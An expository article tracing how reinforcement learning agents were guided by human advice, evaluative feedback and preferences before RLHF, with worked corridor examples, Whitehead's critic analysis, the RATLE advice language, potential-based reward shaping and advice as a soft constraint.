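# Learning from human advice, evaluation and preferences in reinforcement learning before RLHF

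## Reinforcement learning and three ways a person can guide it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Normally a designer writes the rule for calculating that reward beforehand, and the agent then learns without further help. But since the early days of artificial intelligence, researchers have also looked for ways to let a person guide the agent by giving it advice, by praising and blaming its actions, or by saying which of two attempts was better. They tried these ideas on mazes, board games and small robots. From 2017 on, they combined comparisons between attempts with deep neural networks. This became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies now use to tune large language models.

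Researchers have called the person a teacher, an expert, a supervisor, an oracle or a labeller. "Trainer" will do for all of them.

### A corridor of five cells

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning problem down as a Markov decision process: a set of situations, a set of actions, and rules for where each action leads and what it pays. ("Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, and not on how the agent got there.)

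Here is a very small one. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left or right at each step; a move left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. When it enters cell 5 it receives a reward of 1 and the episode, meaning one run from start to finish, ends. Every other move pays 0. The standard terms then look like this:

- The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here its cell: $s \in \{1,2,3,4,5\}$.
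- The *action* is what it does there: $a \in \{\text{left}, \text{right}\}$.
- The *transition function* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Nothing in the corridor happens by chance, so $P(4 \mid 3, \text{right}) = 1$.
- The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent chooses $a$ in $s$. It is the thing the agent has to learn.
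- The *task reward* $R(s,a)$ is the number the environment pays for an action: $R(4,\text{right}) = 1$, and 0 for everything else.
- The *discounted return* adds up the rewards along a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions: $G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much future reward counts. At 0 only the next reward counts. At 0.9 the direct run of four moves has a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, because its reward arrives three moves after the first.

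The *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and following a given policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\; a_0=a\Big]$$

For the policy "always go right", with $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are:

| Cell | Q of going right | Q of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.729 |
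| 4 | 1.000 | 0.810 |

A step left never looks disastrous, because the agent turns round afterwards and still gets to the goal, only later.

The *advantage* measures how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average in that state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Unlike a judgement of right and wrong, it shifts as the agent improves. For an agent that flips a coin at every step, going right from cell 3 has an advantage of about 0.17. For an agent that already goes right every time, the same move has an advantage of exactly 0.

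The agent starts without any of these numbers and has to estimate them. One standard method is Q-learning, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out alongside its main alternatives. The agent keeps a table of guesses. Whenever it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

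The bracket holds the gap between the old guess and a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close. The agent usually takes the action with the highest guess, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

Suppose all the guesses start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. In the first episode, nothing changes until the agent steps from cell 4 into cell 5, when the entry for going right from cell 4 becomes 0.5. If the agent then walks straight to the goal every time, the entry for going right from cell 3 becomes 0.225 in the second episode, and cell 1 gets its first non-zero value in the fourth.

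### Why put a person in the loop

This backward spread is slow, and finding the first reward can take even longer. While its guesses are all zero, the agent can only move at random, and it needs twenty moves on average to cross a corridor that takes four. In a corridor of fifty cells, the average is 2,450. Najar and Chetouani write that unaided exploration often isn't feasible on complex problems, partly because it converges slowly, and that an exploring robot can get into dangerous situations. A bystander who told the agent to go right would save it nearly all of the moves in the longer corridor.

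Task rewards were also hard to write down. Even in the corridor, where the goal is simple, it's easy to go wrong. Suppose the designer tries to speed up learning by adding a bonus of 0.5 for every move to the right. An agent in cell 4 can now finish and collect 1.5, or it can shuttle between cells 3 and 4 forever for a discounted return of about 2.37, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Adding reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists the balance between guiding the agent and defining its goal among the main difficulties of reward design. The survey also gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. In another of its examples, cancer treatment, the designer would want an infinite penalty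 for a patient's death, but standard algorithms can't process one, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite number. When a task has several aims, the designer also has to set numerical trade-offs between them, which may not be known to anyone.

Meanwhile plenty of people who could never write a reward function can tell good behaviour from bad. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare them to a sports coach, who typically can't perform at the athlete's level but whose comments help all the same. The obvious alternative is demonstration, where the person performs the task and the agent imitates. That requires someone who can do the task, and for a simulated body with many joints and no human shape there may be no such person. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement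 Learning from Human Feedback*, raise two further problems: a learner that works from demonstrations struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. (How someone drives need not be how they like to be driven.)

### Advice, evaluative feedback and preferences

*Advice* is an instruction about what to do in a described situation, such as "if you are left of the goal, go right" in the corridor. There are sixteen ways to assign left or right to the four cells where the agent has a choice. This one sentence identifies the correct assignment before the agent has moved, so it carries more information than either of the other two signals.

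Giving general advice takes expertise. As Najar and Chetouani point out, someone who writes general rules has to foresee the situations that will come up and know what the robot can sense and do. The trainer also needs either programming skill or an agent that understands language well. RATLE, an advice-taking system of the 1990s, accepted if-then rules and loops, which suit a trainer who can program. A suggestion made on the spot, such as "go right now", is easier to give because the agent is already in the situation and the trainer doesn't have to describe it. But the agent then has to work out how widely the suggestion applies, for example to this cell or to every cell, and in a fast task the moment may pass before the trainer has spoken.

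*Evaluative feedback* is a positive or negative signal about what the agent has just done. If the agent steps from cell 3 to cell 2, the trainer presses a button for −1; if it steps back, the trainer presses +1. The trainer only needs a sense of whether each move was good, but must be present and attentive. Each press comes after the fact and concerns a single action in a single state. A −1 implies what the agent should have done only if there was one alternative; for a robot arm with twenty possible motions, it doesn't indicate which of the other nineteen to try. Najar and Chetouani report that people notice this limit and, when they have no other channel, start using praise to steer what the agent does next, which learning algorithms generally don't account for.

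It is also not obvious what the trainer's number measures, and Zhang and colleagues group the methods by how they treat it. Some treat a +1 as task reward. TAMER, a method from 2008 that learns to predict the trainer's feedback, treats it roughly as a Q-value, and the later COACH treats it as an advantage. In the corridor, a trainer who praises by Q-value will keep rewarding the step right from cell 3 indefinitely, whereas one who praises by advantage will stop as the agent gets good at it. An agent built for the first kind of trainer could misread the second kind's silence.

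A *preference* is a judgement that one thing is better than another, with no number attached. Suppose the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and then to the goal in one run, and straight to the goal in a second. The trainer says that the second run was better. Wirth and colleagues consider comparisons of whole trajectories the least demanding kind for the trainer, because she can see how each one turned out. To compare two single actions properly, she would have to know where each leads in the long run.

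The difficult part is left to the learner, which has to work out whether the trainer objected to the step left, the second visit to cell 1, or the length of the run. One comparison can't settle this. Deciding which earlier actions a piece of feedback refers to is called the credit assignment problem, and it is hardest with this signal. Different starting points can add to the confusion, because a run that begins in cell 4 will look better than one that begins in cell 1 regardless of the agent's skill. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between runs from different starting states. Zhang and colleagues note that watching two recordings before each answer also takes the trainer time and effort, and that shorter clips give finer information but require more questions.

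In theory, then, a preference is the least informative of these signals. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) makes the point formally, noting that preferences can be worked out from rewards and so arguably contain less information. The two runs above have returns of 0.729 and 0.590, and the answer would still be "the second was better" if the first had been ten times worse. But that argument compares preferences with *correct* numbers, and it is doubtful that people can supply those. As Kaufmann and colleagues observe, a rating on its own has no reference point, so the person giving it must keep their ratings consistent unaided, while a comparison provides a baseline. Wirth and colleagues likewise leave open whether numeric ratings still contain the extra information when a human expert gives them. The case for preferences depends on that doubt, which only experiments with people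 can resolve.

The signals also differ in how they usually relate to the task reward. Advice normally supplements the reward, so an agent given bad advice can in principle discover this from experience. Preferences normally replace the reward, so the trainer's judgement defines the task and a consistent mistake by the trainer becomes part of the goal. Evaluative feedback has been used both ways.

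### What "RLHF" refers to

In the narrow sense, RLHF is a method in which people compare pairs of outputs, a neural network called the reward model learns to give the preferred output in each pair a higher score, and a deep reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, also a neural network, to score well with the reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) attributes this loop to work that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. Christiano and colleagues called it preference-based reinforcement learning, and Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term "RLHF" to papers from 2021 and 2022. Kaufmann and colleagues prefer a broader usage that covers any human feedback that defines the agent's objective, which would include some experiments from the 2000s. The narrow sense is more useful for history, so "before RLHF"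 here means before the 2017 work combined human comparisons, a neural reward model and deep reinforcement learning.

### Human trainers and simulated ones

Many experiments on learning from human feedback replace the human with a program that has access to the task reward and uses it to give the feedback an ideal trainer would give. In the corridor, this simulated trainer gives +1 for every step right and −1 for every step left. When comparing runs, it always picks the one with the higher return.

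There are good reasons to test with simulated users, since people are slow and expensive. Even for language models, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes good preference data as costly and time-consuming to collect. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used simulated users throughout, justifies them as quick and repeatable, with an accuracy and availability that the experimenter can set, but claims only that such tests are indicative. Wirth and colleagues found that nearly all preference-based methods, apart from a few robotics and board-game applications, had been tested on classic toy problems, with preferences computed from known returns. On these problems, the best methods needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy. That figure measures how much correct information the algorithm needs, not how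 many answers a bored person would have to give.

People also differ from these programs in how they give feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore the rest, others mostly punish, and some hardly respond. They also report a test with synthetic feedback in which the convergence of several learning methods depended critically on whether the feedback matched each method's assumptions. This is the main reason for caution about simulated trainers, since the researcher who designs the learner usually writes the simulated trainer too, and the two are likely to share assumptions.

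Adding random errors to a simulated trainer makes it only somewhat more realistic, because people also make systematic errors. If the simulated trainer answers wrongly at random one time in ten, the learner can average out the mistakes, but more data won't correct for a person who always presses the button one step late. A simulated trainer is still a fair way to compare two algorithms on identical input, and it can show that a method fails even with perfect answers. A method's success with a simulated trainer is not necessarily an upper limit on what it could achieve with people, since a person who understands the task may praise useful intermediate steps that earn no programmed reward.

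## Programs that take advice, 1958 to 1996

The idea of guiding a program with advice is about three decades older than Q-learning. McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker at a symposium near London in November 1958 and described it in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960). To solve problems, the program would hold a list of sentences in a formal language, deduce what immediately followed from them, and act whenever a conclusion was a command. In the corridor, someone might tell it that the goal is in cell 5 and that an agent to the left of its goal should go right. If its list also said that it was in cell 3, it would deduce the command "go right" and carry it out.

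In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky described the Advice Taker as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences, so a person could state facts and leave the program to work out what to do. They also planned a programming language to write it in, which became Lisp. McCarthy wanted the person giving the advice to need little or no knowledge of how the program worked or what information it already had, a standard that proved hard to meet in later advice-taking systems.

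The advice taker McCarthy described had no reward to learn from. If someone wrongly told it that the goal was in cell 1, it would deduce "go left" and could not discover the mistake by deduction. A reinforcement learner can learn from experience that going left never leads to a reward, and by the early 1990s several researchers were trying to combine reinforcement learning with outside help.

### How much time a helper can save

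Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how long a Q-learner needs to solve a task for the first time, alone and with help. To make the mathematics tractable, he assumed that every action is deterministic and can be undone by another action, that the only reward comes on reaching the goal, and that all Q-values start at zero. He also assumed that no state is more than $k$ steps from the goal, and that the proportions of actions leading one step closer, one step further away, or neither are the same at every distance shorter than $k$.

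Like the corridor agent, such a learner moves at random until it first reaches the goal, so its search time depends on $P_+$, the probability that a random move which changes the distance to the goal increases it. Suppose that the learner starts $i$ steps from the goal and that every move changes the distance, except at the outer boundary, where moves away have no effect. With $r = P_+/(1-P_+)$, the random-walk calculation behind Whitehead's proof gives an expected search time of

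$$T = \frac{1}{2P_+ - 1}\left[\frac{r^{\,k-i+1}\,(r^{\,i}-1)}{r-1} - i\right]$$

when $P_+$ is not exactly one half, and $T = i(2k-i+1)$ when it is. For a learner that starts 10 steps from the goal, the expected number of moves is:

| Furthest distance $k$ | 45% of moves lead away | 50% lead away | 55% lead away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95 | 310 | about 2,500 |
| 40 | 100 | 710 | about 146,000 |
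| 100 | 100 | 1,910 | about 25 billion |

The corridor belongs in the middle column, where search is slow but manageable. In the right-hand column, search time grows exponentially with $k$, although the goal is still only 10 steps away. Whitehead thought this was the usual case in interesting problems. For example, a robot that builds an engine by fitting parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than something helpful.

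He then added an external critic, a mentor who watches the learner and comments on its latest move. At each step, the critic comments with probability $P_{\text{critic}}$ and is always right, giving a fixed positive number if the move was optimal and its negative if it wasn't. The learner stores a running average $B(s,a)$ of the comments on each action, separate from the task reward, and chooses the action with the highest total $Q(s,a) + B(s,a)$. The average decays when the critic doesn't comment, so the learner can forget old comments if the task changes.

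With the critic's help, the expected time is at most $k\,|S|\,b / P_{\text{critic}}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $b$ the number of actions in each. The time no longer grows exponentially with $k$, and a critic who comments half as often only doubles the bound. But the time can still grow with the number of states, because the learner hears each comment after it has left the state the comment applies to. If it goes left from cell 3, it learns that this was wrong when it is already in cell 2, where the comment is no use.

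If the learner can undo a bad move and try again from the same place, this problem disappears. With a critic who judges every move, and again with no neutral moves, the bound falls to

$$\left[\frac{2}{1-P_+} - 1\right] i$$

For the learner in the right-hand column this is about 34 moves, whether $k$ is 20 or 100. Restarting the task after a bad move also makes the time depend only on the length of the solution. Whitehead suspected that many learners wouldn't need either device, since a learner that generalises between similar states can immediately use a comment about cell 3 when it is in cell 2.

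The reduction from billions of moves to 34 depends on a critic who knows the best action in every state, and such a critic has already solved the task. Whitehead acknowledged that the method is limited to skilled and attentive critics, because poor feedback biases the learner in the wrong direction. He also reported simulations in which the learner coped well with noisy and missing feedback. A running average smooths out random noise but not a mistake the critic makes every time. All these critics were programs or formulas rather than people.

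In Whitehead's other method, learning by watching, the learner observes other agents and treats their states, actions and rewards as its own experience, so it needs no critic. In a group of $n$ equally ignorant learners, the search time falls towards its minimum roughly in proportion to $1/n$, because any of them may find the goal by chance and the others all see it. If one of the agents is already skilled, and the learner restarts whenever it has been lost for too long, the search time is again linear in the length of the solution. Here too the assumptions are generous, because the learner has to recognise correctly everything the others do and receive.

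Whitehead noted that the critic could name an action instead of answering only yes or no. Clouse and Utgoff (1992) used this kind of help in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*. Their teacher watches the learner's overall progress and supplies an action when it is doing badly. When the teacher does this, the program also clears its record of recent actions, so that the learner's own bad moves don't share the credit for whatever the teacher's action achieves. This teacher has far less to do than a critic who judges every move, but each action supplied still applies only to the current situation.

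### RATLE's advice language

Advice given as a general rule can cover situations that haven't come up yet. In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994), Maclin and Shavlik described a learner whose trainer can watch it play and interrupt at any time with a short program of such rules. They developed the system, RATLE, further in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996).

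Their test task was a small video game in which the agent has to collect rewards and survive among enemies and obstacles. It has nine actions: it can move or push in each of four directions, or do nothing. The agent divides its surroundings into sectors and calculates what percentage of each sector each type of object fills. A neural network takes these percentages as input and produces one Q-value for each action. The network has hidden units between input and output, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number. Q-learning adjusts these weights, whereas the corridor agent adjusted entries in a table.

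In *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a university lecture about the 1994 paper, Nandivada (2000) explains the advice language and shows the network that results. A simple piece of advice has a condition and an action. In one example, the condition is `IF An Enemy IS (Near ∧ West) ∧ An Obstacle IS (Near ∧ North)`, where ∧ means "and". The action, marked by the word `MULTIACTION`, is to `MoveEast` and then `MoveNorth`, which is meant to take the agent around the obstacle and away from the enemy.

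The language also has loops. In another example, the trainer advises the agent that when it is surrounded, an enemy is near and it can push east, it should repeatedly push east and then move east until it is no longer surrounded or can no longer push. The trainer can write this in a few lines because the terms `Surrounded` and `OKtoPushEast` are already defined in a form the system can compile.

Nandivada relates RATLE's design to five steps that Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow set out in 1981 for any program that takes advice. Someone gives the advice, and the program puts it into an internal form, turns that into something it can carry out, combines it with what it already knows, and judges whether the advice was good. RATLE uses Q-learning for the last step.

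### From a sentence to hidden units

To insert a rule, RATLE adds new hidden units to the network that the agent is already using. The technique extends KBANN, an earlier method for turning logical rules into neural networks. In the example of the enemy and the obstacle, the translation goes as follows. (The weights here are illustrative, and each condition is simplified to a 1 for true or a 0 for false.)

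1. RATLE creates a hidden unit, A, to detect the situation. Let $x_1$ be 1 if an enemy is near and to the west, and $x_2$ be 1 if an obstacle is near and to the north. A should be active only if both are true. Weights of 4 and a threshold of 6 achieve this:

$$h_A = \sigma(4x_1 + 4x_2 - 6), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

   With both conditions true, $h_A$ is 0.88. With only one it is 0.12, and with neither it is close to 0.

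2. RATLE connects A to the output for `MoveEast`, here with a weight of 2. In the situation that the rule describes, this raises the Q-value of moving east by $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$.

3. The second step of the plan needs a memory, since the enemy may no longer be to the west once the agent has moved. A therefore also feeds a unit called State 1, and at the next step a new input reports whether State 1 was active a moment ago.

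4. A further unit, B, becomes active when that input is on and the agent's previous action was `MoveEast`. B has a strong connection to the output for `MoveNorth`, so the agent now favours going north.

A loop works similarly, but it needs a memory unit for each step in its body and a connection that restarts the body while the conditions hold.

The agent can still ignore the advice. Suppose that before the advice, the network valued moving east at 0.3 in this situation and pushing north at 0.9. The advice raises the value of moving east to 2.06, so the agent tries it. If another action had been valued at 2.5, the agent would have taken that action instead, and B would have stayed inactive because the agent hadn't moved east.

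Later learning adjusts the new weights like any others. Suppose moving east turns out to be worth only 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first move east lowers the weight from A to `MoveEast` from 2 to about 1.86. If that were the only weight to change, and the agent survived 17 such moves, the estimate for moving east would then be below 0.9, and the agent would stop following the bad advice and go back to pushing north.

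Training can also correct a partly wrong rule by adding an exception that the trainer didn't write. If moving east is a good idea except when a second enemy is waiting there, and A has a weak connection to the sensor for that enemy, training can make that connection strongly negative. A weight of −4 would bring $h_A$ back down to 0.12 whenever the second enemy appeared.

This is the main difference from Whitehead's critic. There the task reward never changes $B$, so a critic who keeps repeating a mistake maintains the bias. In RATLE the advice becomes part of the agent's estimate of the task reward, and experience can override it. But experience corrects the estimate only for situations the agent encounters. If a rule makes the agent avoid a safe part of the board, the agent may rarely go there to discover the mistake.

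### What the experiments found

Maclin and Shavlik tested four sets of advice. In the main experiment, the agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one set, and trained for another 2,000. Agents without advice trained for 3,000 episodes, so both groups had the same amount of practice. Nandivada gives these averages:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
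|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets raised the total reward, by between 30% and 52%. Maclin and Shavlik reported these gains as significant at the 99% level, although Nandivada complains that they didn't say which statistical method they used.

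The other columns are better evidence that the agents were using the advice. The advice about eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number captured, and the advice about being surrounded kept agents alive longest. The extra capacity from the added hidden units would not explain why the gains matched the content of the advice so closely. But the agents that captured the most enemies didn't earn the most reward. Advice improves the behaviour the trainer thought of, which may not be the behaviour that earns the most reward.

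In another experiment, Maclin and Shavlik gave the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000, and the agents eventually reached the same level of reward in each case. The habits an agent had formed over 2,000 episodes didn't prevent it from using a new rule. A trainer can therefore watch an agent for a while and write advice about the mistakes it makes, without having to foresee them.

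Nandivada lists as a weakness of the 1994 version of RATLE that it accepted only one piece of advice. In 1996 Maclin and Shavlik reported that giving more advice later brought further gains. They also found their method more powerful than a naive technique for using advice. A simple alternative to RATLE would be to obey a rule whenever its condition holds, but a rule kept outside the network can't improve with practice.

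Maclin and Shavlik's claim of significant gains is explicitly about *good* advice. The four sets of advice were finished programs in RATLE's own language, apparently written by the researchers. So this was human advice, but from people who had designed the language and knew the game. The results show that a reinforcement learner can benefit from an expert's rules, but not how often an ordinary player would write rules as good as these.

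### What the advice cost

With RATLE, one short program of advice from the trainer helped the agent more than a good deal of extra practice did. The trainer also didn't need to know anything about the network's weights or what the agent had learned so far. In that respect RATLE came fairly close to what McCarthy had wanted.

Giving advice this way required expertise. The trainer had to write without mistakes in a formal language, know the agent's nine actions, and have a good idea of how to play. Before anyone could write `Surrounded`, somebody had to define it in terms of the agent's sensors. Even "near" and "west" had to be defined, because the network received percentages for sectors and a programmer had to specify which sectors counted. A new game would need a new vocabulary. The reported gains come from comparing agents after equal numbers of episodes, so they don't account for the hours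 people spent on preparation.

A later paper from the same research group, *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning* (Torrey, Walker and colleagues, including Maclin and Shavlik, 2008), shows how specific such knowledge can be. Torrey and colleagues gave a simulated football player a single rule, which told it to shoot at a part of the goal if that part was less than 10 units away and the angle between it and the goalkeeper was more than 40 degrees. The rule made scoring more likely until about the 1,750th training game. Most people who watch football could say "shoot when you're close and the keeper has left a gap", and later researchers did try to let trainers give advice in ordinary English. But somebody still has to specify the distance and the angle, and a person who understands football well may get them wrong. Torrey and colleagues expected human advice to be imperfect for this sort of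 reason, so they treated it as a soft constraint that the learner could partly violate when its own experience conflicted with it.

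## Learning from advice that may be wrong, 1999 to 2013

RATLE's agents could unlearn a bad rule, but Maclin and Shavlik had no proof that the agents always would. From 1999 on, several groups worked on ways to guide a learner that would limit the damage from wrong guidance.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping had already failed in practice. Klassen (2016), in a lecture titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. The bonus of 0.5 for every move right in the corridor fails for the same reason, since the agent can gain net reward by making a round trip.

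Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that Klassen's lecture explains, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent then receives this bonus on top of the task reward:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose cells 1 to 4 of the corridor have potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Cell 5 has a potential of 0 because the episode ends there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonuses near the goal are:

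| Move | Flat bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.35 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.60 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 1.5 = −1.50 |

The agent now pays for going left. Without discounting, the bonuses for a step right and a step back would be 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel exactly. With discounting, a lap from cell 4 to cell 3 and back costs the agent 0.285. Over a trajectory of $T$ moves, the potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

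$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right is zero once the episode has ended, and it approaches zero if the episode goes on forever. The bonuses from cell 4 therefore add up to −1.5 whatever the agent does. Shuttling forever has a return of −1.5, and finishing at once has a return of −0.5. The difference of 1 is the task reward for reaching the goal.

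Every policy loses the same amount $\Phi(s_0)$, so the bonus can't change which policies are optimal, as the theorem states. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the rewards, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterised all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. In 2025, researchers were still choosing potential-based shaping for its guarantee.

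The guarantee doesn't cover how long learning takes. If the potentials rose towards cell 1, going right would still be the best policy, but the agent would spend its early episodes being rewarded for going left. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which a designer would know only after solving the task. In the corridor, these values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With them as potentials, every move right earns a total reward of exactly 0 and every move left earns less, so an agent whose guesses start at zero needs to try each wrong move only once.

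A rough estimate can still help. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of moves remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. They reported that potentials like this substantially reduced learning time. The estimate came from researchers who understood the grid, so this was expert guidance.

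### From good places to good actions

A potential works like a first guess at the Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that an agent can drop the bonus and instead start with its Q-values raised by $\Phi$. It will make the same updates and, under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, behave identically. In the corridor, the designer could fill the table with 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and leave the reward alone. This helps explain why a bad potential does no permanent harm, since Q-learning eventually overwrites its first guesses.

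But both entries for cell 3 would start at 1, so the agent would still choose its first move from there at random. A potential over states can express that cell 4 is a good place to be, but not that the agent should go right.

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore gave potentials to actions as well. Their *look-ahead advice* uses the action $a'$ that the agent will take next:

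$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

Suppose the potential is 0.5 for going right and 0 for going left. The agent's learned Q-values end up lower than the true ones by $\Phi(s,a)$. In cell 3, they are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for going right and 0.729 for going left, so an agent that compared them directly would go left. The agent therefore adds $\Phi(s,a)$ back whenever it chooses an action. Before learning, it compares 0.5 with 0 and goes right from its first move. After learning, it compares 0.9 with 0.729, as it would without advice. If the advice had wrongly favoured going left, the agent would have started in the wrong direction, but the final comparison would be the same.

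*Look-back advice* uses the previous action instead:

$$F_t = \Phi(s_t,a_t) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The agent receives a bonus of 0.5 as soon as it goes right, then loses that amount at the next step, plus a little extra to offset the discounting. It loses the same amount whichever action it takes next, so the deduction doesn't favour either action and the agent has nothing to add back. However, the bonus now depends on how the agent reached its current state, and a table with one entry per state and action can only store an average over the different ways of getting there.

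Both methods accept arbitrary advice, but the designer has to express its strength in units of reward. If the designer had given a bad suggestion a strength of 50 instead of 0.5, the agent would have needed far more experience to unlearn it.

### Advice as a soft constraint

The Wisconsin group that built RATLE ran into the same problem with units. In an earlier version of their next system, a trainer could tell a simulated footballer that the Q-value of shooting should be at least 1 when the player was within 15 metres of the goal and the angle between the goal's centre and the goalkeeper was at least 25 degrees. Few people who know football could say whether 1 is a sensible value. In *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression* (2005), Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues let the trainer say instead that shooting is better than passing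 in those situations.

Formally, a rule of this kind picks out a region of states and requires one action's Q-value to exceed another's by a margin $\beta$:

$$Bx \le d \;\Longrightarrow\; Q_p(x) - Q_n(x) \ge \beta$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers describing the state, $B$ and $d$ hold the rule's conditions, $p$ is the preferred action, and $n$ is the other action. The designer can set $\beta$ to a small positive number, so the trainer doesn't need to know about Q-values.

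In the experiments, each action's Q-function was a weighted sum, $Q_a(x) = w_a^\top x + b_a$. (Kernels, which the method's name refers to, would allow more complicated functions.) The program finds the weights for all the actions together by solving

$$\min \sum_a \big(\|w_a\|_1 + \nu|b_a| + C\|s_a\|_1\big) + \sum_i \big(\mu_1\|z_i\|_1 + \mu_2\zeta_i\big)$$

subject to, for each action $a$ and each piece of advice $i$,

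$$-s_a \le A_a w_a + b_a - y_a \le s_a$$

$$-z_i \le w_p - w_n + B_i^\top u_i \le z_i$$

$$-d_i^\top u_i + \zeta_i \ge \beta_i - b_p + b_n, \qquad u_i,\zeta_i \ge 0$$

The first constraint fits the learned function to the agent's experience. The rows of $A_a$ are states in which the agent took action $a$, $y_a$ holds estimates of the action's value in those states, and $s_a$ measures how far the learned function is from those estimates. The other two constraints express the advice. A rule covers infinitely many states, so the program can't check them one by one. Instead, it searches for non-negative numbers $u_i$ that prove the rule for the whole region. If $w_p - w_n = -B_i^\top u_i$, then the difference between the two Q-values can't fall below $b_p - b_n - d_i^\top u_i$ anywhere in the region. The slack variables $z_i$ and $\zeta_i$ allow the learned function to break the rule, subject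 to a penalty.

An example with one feature, the distance to the goal, shows the trade-off. Suppose the advice is that within 15 metres shooting should beat passing by at least 0.5, but the agent's games suggest that it beats passing by $1.7 - 0.1x$ at a distance of $x$ metres. At 15 metres that is only 0.2, so $\zeta$ has to make up the missing 0.3. Maclin and colleagues set $\mu_2$ to 100 at the start, so the penalty for breaking the rule is 30. They also chose $C$ so that an average error of 0.3 in an action's predictions adds a penalty of 30. Leaving aside the terms that keep the weights small, breaking the rule and raising every prediction for shooting by 0.3 therefore have the same penalty at first. But the penalties for breaking advice shrink with the number of games, by a factor of $e^{-\text{games}/2500}$. After 2,500 games the penalty for breaking the rule is only about 11, so fitting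 the data and breaking the rule gives the lower total penalty.

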